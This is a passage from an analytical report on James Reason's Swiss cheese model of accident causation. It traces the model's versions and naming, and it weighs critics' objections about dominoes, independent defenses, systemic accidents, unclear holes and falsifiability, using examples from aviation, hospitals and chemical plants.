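The drawing in the BMJ article shows slices with holes and an arrow passing through them from "hazards" to "losses". It omits Mark III's triangle, along with the organization, the workplace and the unsafe acts. The text distinguishes active failures from latent conditions, but the drawing uses the same kind of hole for both.

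Even the arrow's meaning is unclear. It could stand for a hazard, a sequence of events or just an opportunity. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker remarked in *Pure Reason*, a tribute published by Safeguard, that Reason left everyone wondering what the arrow was.

Reason simplified the model for readers who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power did. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the simplified version has been cited more and has influenced practice more than any of his others. But its readers could easily remember the picture without learning the organizational theory it was supposed to illustrate.

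### Where the cheese came from

Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, probably came up with the Swiss cheese comparison. Flight Safety Australia credits him with the name and quotes Reason as saying, "I am indebted to him, because I love the name." Larouzee and Le Coze date Lee's suggestion to the early 1990s. Reason told Larouzee in 2014 that the round holes in one of his own 1990 drawings had inspired the suggestion.

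Writers disagree about when the Swiss cheese model began. Larouzee and Le Coze date it to the BMJ article, though they note that the 1995 aviation book Lee co-wrote had already made some use of the idea. Sherwood Jones applies the name to the 1997 version and calls that year's book the influential one. Pidgeon and colleagues date the model to *Human Error*, though Dekker saw only a "rudimentary image" of it there.

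The holes in the model go back to 1990 and the cheese slices to 1997 at the latest, and the BMJ article later made the picture famous. Hopkins reproduces a drawing from page 12 of Reason's 1997 book that already looks like slices of Swiss cheese, five pages before the fuller Mark III. It labels some holes as the result of active failures and others as the result of latent conditions, which the BMJ drawing does not. Reason's own history of the model, in a 2006 report for the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, also places cheese slices in the 1997 book. Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce only the fuller drawing from that book, which may explain why they give a later date.

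Aviation adopted the model before Reason drew it as slices of Swiss cheese. Flight Safety Australia's *The absent-minded professor who made a safer world* (2025) reports that Australian investigators used it in 1991 for a near collision at Sydney Airport and again for the 1993 Monarch Airlines crash, which killed seven people, and that it later became part of the international rules on accident investigation. In medicine, Reason served on the committee that produced *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000), a report that urged Britain's National Health Service to discuss errors openly and to look for their causes in the system.

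## Do the main objections to the model hold?

Critics of the Swiss cheese model have mostly criticized the BMJ drawing of 2000. Larouzee and Le Coze reviewed the criticism and found that none of it addressed Reason's other versions. Their claim is slightly too strong, since one of the critiques came out a month before the BMJ article. But the critics' focus on that drawing helps explain why an objection can be right about it and still be wrong about the theory.

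### Is it Heinrich's row of dominoes?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in 2011 that the model was "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model". Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, described an injury in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) as the last of five falling dominoes. The first four were the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and the accident. Few people in safety science still defend this theory, so the comparison amounts to dismissing Reason's model.

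Hopkins replied in an essay for a volume in Reason's honor. He distinguishes sufficient causes from necessary ones. A sufficient cause brings about its effect as long as nothing else changes, as when one domino knocks over the next. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened. In Reason's model, each barrier failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, because if the first barrier fails, the second will normally hold.

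This is a better answer to the comparison with real dominoes than to the comparison with Heinrich. As Hopkins points out, Heinrich admitted that people with faults may not act unsafely and that unsafe acts may not cause accidents. Heinrich also told engineers to concentrate on the middle domino, the unsafe act or mechanical hazard, because removing it would prevent the injury. He therefore treated the middle domino as necessary but not sufficient, which is how Hopkins describes a hole in the cheese.

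The reply also fits the 1997 drawings, which Hopkins uses, better than it fits Mark I. Every slice in those drawings is a defense, whereas most of the planes in Mark I were parts of production, and a failure in one tended to cause failures in the next. The 2006 Eurocontrol report, which Reason co-wrote, likens Mark I's logic to Heinrich's.

Leveson is therefore partly right about the shape of the 1990 model, in which causes run one way toward the accident, but wrong about its content. Heinrich's sequence starts with the worker's family background and Reason's with the decisions of senior managers, so investigators using the two models would look in different places. She also says in her 2011 book that the model assumes a single root cause and overlooks foundations laid years before an accident, but the idea of latent conditions contradicts both claims.

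### Does it assume that defenses fail independently?

Leveson also wrote that the model assumes the barriers are independent. That assumption would make a well-defended system look much safer than it is. The following example uses numbers invented for this report.

As in the earlier example of the three safeguards, defenses that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together only 1 time in 1,000,000 if they are independent. Now suppose that they share a latent condition, such as a maintenance backlog, which is present 1% of the time. While it is present, each defense fails half the time. Each defense's overall failure rate is still 1 in 100, so its failure rate during the other 99% of the time, *q*, must satisfy

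0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × *q* = 0.01.

This gives a *q* of about 0.00505. If the defenses otherwise fail independently, both with the backlog and without it, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.00505³ ≈ 0.00125 + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00125, or about 1 in 800.

That is 1,250 times the figure for independent defenses, although testing each defense separately would give the same failure rate of 1 in 100 in both cases. Adding a fourth defense with the same weakness would only halve the risk, to about 1 in 1,600. Clearing the backlog for good would reduce the risk to about 1 in 8 million, if each defense then kept its lower failure rate.

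Real defenses do share weaknesses. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs of all three. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many defenses at Bhopal, where the plant's refrigeration had been turned off.

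Reason's theory allows for such cases. A latent condition high in an organization can weaken several defenses at once, and in Mark III the slices stand above a single triangle of causes. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, but says this is "not the fault of the model".

The drawing is partly to blame for the objection that the model treats accidents as matters of chance. The BMJ version shows separate slices with nothing connecting them, so the holes seem to line up by luck. Thomas Perneger, a health researcher in Geneva, described the model this way in 2005, with holes that open and close at random and lead to harm when they align by chance. The objection holds against the drawing but not against the theory, although Reason never provided a way to estimate how strongly a shared condition makes defenses fail together.

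### Can an accident happen when nothing has failed?

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorts accident models into three families. In simple linear models, such as Heinrich's, one event leads to the next. In complex linear models, where he puts Reason's, latent conditions combine with unsafe acts. In systemic models, causes and effects act on one another. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust how they work, usually successfully, and that an accident can result when ordinary variations happen to combine. If so, there may be no holes for an investigator to find.

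Leveson gives a hospital example in *Safety-III* (2026). A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. But this type of surgery was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told her, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The usual handoff between doctor and nurse did not mention the drug, because there had been no need to mention it until then.

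The staff were working much as they always had, but Reason's terms still describe the case fairly well. The hospital introduced a new operation without updating the handoff, which left a latent condition and a missing defense.

The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 is a harder case. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and warming its reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that this liquid could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective devices worked as designed.

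The untested catalyst and the flaw in the protective system's design are both clear latent conditions. But the drawing, in which a hole lets a hazard through, cannot show a defense that makes matters worse by doing its job, as this one did when it added to the pressure. Dekker likewise objected in 2006 that the model encourages people to check each part of a system separately and lose sight of the whole. The medical article *Hot cheese* accepts that critics have found the drawing too static, and proposes a replacement with more realistic layers.

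Hollnagel was one of Reason's co-authors on the 2006 Eurocontrol report. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, the report concedes that the model was never meant to be scientific in the strict sense. Two years later, Reason wrote that the model was mainly about how unsafe acts and latent conditions combine to breach barriers, though he still considered it systemic. He added that there was no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness mattered more. On that view, other models may explain some accidents better.

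Leveson does not accept Hollnagel's alternative either. She argues that variation in people's work threatens safety only when it goes beyond safe boundaries. After a collision, investigators already know why drivers normally brake in time and need to find out why this driver did not. But she also says that people usually can't tell where the boundaries are until they have crossed them, which is close to Hollnagel's reason for studying ordinary work.

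The objection is sound for defenses that interact. The claim that nothing had failed is harder to establish, because a latent condition need not be anyone's error, so an investigator can nearly always find one. The model can be defended this way, but it becomes less informative.

### What exactly are the holes?

Dekker complained in 2002 that the drawing does not show how the causes of an accident are connected. Two American aviation psychologists, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, made the more practical complaint that the model does not specify what the holes are, so aircraft accident investigators cannot tell from it what to look for. In February 2000, Shappell and Wiegmann published the *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, or HFACS, which lists the holes.

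| HFACS level | Examples of its categories |
|---|---|
| Organizational influences | Resource management, organizational climate |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, failure to correct a known problem |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, poor crew coordination |
| Unsafe acts | Decision errors, skill-based errors, violations |

In HFACS, an investigator assigns each human cause to a category, and an airline or air force can then count how often each category occurs across many accidents. HFACS follows the first four planes of Mark I fairly closely, but it has no level for defenses. In the Herald disaster, the sleeping assistant bosun would fit under preconditions. An investigator could not record the missing warning light as a gap in a defense and would have to record the decision not to fit it instead.

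Some users now mistake these levels for Reason's own. In *Safety*, an article from a US Air Force Reserve safety office, Manno (2014) presents these four levels as Reason's model and describes the office's job as getting to "the root cause". Hopkins is right that Reason's theory does not assume a single root cause, but Leveson's criticism fits how some people use it.

Reason answered the complaint that the model lacks detail by saying he had left local particulars to investigators. This is reasonable for a general model, because a ferry and an operating room have different weak points. But it does not help if investigators disagree about what the general terms mean.

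Perneger tested this in the 2005 paper *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. He collected 48 usable questionnaires at a health care quality conference in Amsterdam and 111 online, but analyzed only the 85 from people who said they were very or quite familiar with the model. These respondents came from 31 countries, and most worked in health policy or quality management. Seventy-six of them considered the model very or quite useful.

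The questionnaire included the BMJ drawing with the words "hazards" and "losses" hidden. Its questions covered what a slice, a hole and the arrow represented, where an active error appeared, and how to make health care safer. Each had five possible answers, and people could tick as many as they liked.

| Question | Answer that fits Reason's model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| What is a slice? | A barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
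| What is a hole? | A weakness in defenses against error | 64% |
| What is a hole? | A latent error | 33% |
| What is a hole? | An unsafe act | 20% |
| What is the arrow? | The path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| Where is an active error? | One of the holes | 31% |
| How can health care be made safer? | Plug a hole | 89% |
| How can health care be made safer? | Add a slice | 32% |

Most people understood the barriers and their weaknesses, but few could identify the active failures and latent conditions that make the model a theory of organizations. More people thought the arrow represented a series of events leading to a medical error (60%) than the path to patient harm. This supports Dekker's remark about the arrow.

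Perneger reports an average of 15.3 correct answers out of 23, or about two-thirds, after setting aside two ambiguous answers. This score overstates how well respondents understood the model, because leaving a wrong answer blank counted as correct. A person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, people ticked 5.3 of the 11 answers that fit the model and 2 of the 12 that did not.

The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger had not tested the questionnaire's reliability. Hiding the two labels probably also made the arrow harder to interpret. Still, people who said they were very familiar with the model scored no better than those who said they were quite familiar with it. Of all the objections, the complaint that the holes are unclear has the most direct evidence. HFACS solves this problem only for investigators who use it.

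### How far back should investigators look?

Reason himself raised another objection, writing in his 1997 book that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes remote in time and place from the accident. In 2004, Mark Young, Steven Shorrock and two colleagues warned that investigations based on the model could turn into a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even when the main cause was human error in the traditional sense. A year later they observed that only Reason seemed to question the use of the model.

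Leveson makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the model neglects systemic causes. Her own analysis of Moerdijk extends to the Dutch regulators, who checked mainly that the company had the right procedures on paper. How far back an investigator should look thus depends partly on what they hope to change.

Hopkins offers a rule for deciding when to stop tracing causes. Every accident has an infinite number of necessary causes, including the victim coming to work that day, so investigators should concentrate on those that somebody can control. The rule excludes trivial causes, but investigators who follow it can still trace an accident back to government decisions, because ministers control regulators' budgets and legislators control building codes. It also does not show which changes would prevent the most accidents.

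Dekker worries that hindsight makes the warning signs look obvious and the people involved look careless. Hopkins accepts that this is a danger when the purpose is to assign blame, as in a negligence case. But when the purpose is prevention, he considers hindsight an advantage, because investigators can see what the participants could not.

His reply is only partly convincing. Even investigators who blame nobody know which of a company's many weak points contributed to the accident, and they may recommend fixing those while worse ones remain. Reason's advice to look for latent conditions before an accident avoids this problem, but the investigations that Shorrock and his colleagues criticized begin after an accident, so their warning still applies.

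### Could any evidence refute the model?

An investigator can describe any accident as the holes lining up and the absence of one as some slice holding, so neither outcome counts against the model.

Methods for finding hazards are easier to test, because researchers can check whether they identify the causes of an accident that the analysts don't know about. Leveson reports a 2022 comparison of her own method, STPA, with HAZOP at a fertilizer plant. In HAZOP, an established method, a team considers how flows, pressures and other conditions might depart from the design. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve problem that contributed to the fire, while the smaller STPA team anticipated the causes. This was one plant and one incident, and HAZOP is not based on Reason's model, so the result is not evidence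 against the Swiss cheese model.

The test Reason set in 1990 could have failed, because indicators of a system's health might not have predicted accidents. He set no such test for the general picture. In the 2006 report he acknowledged that standard scientific methods could not refute it, and wrote, "There is no 'crucial experiment' that can be used to reject the model."
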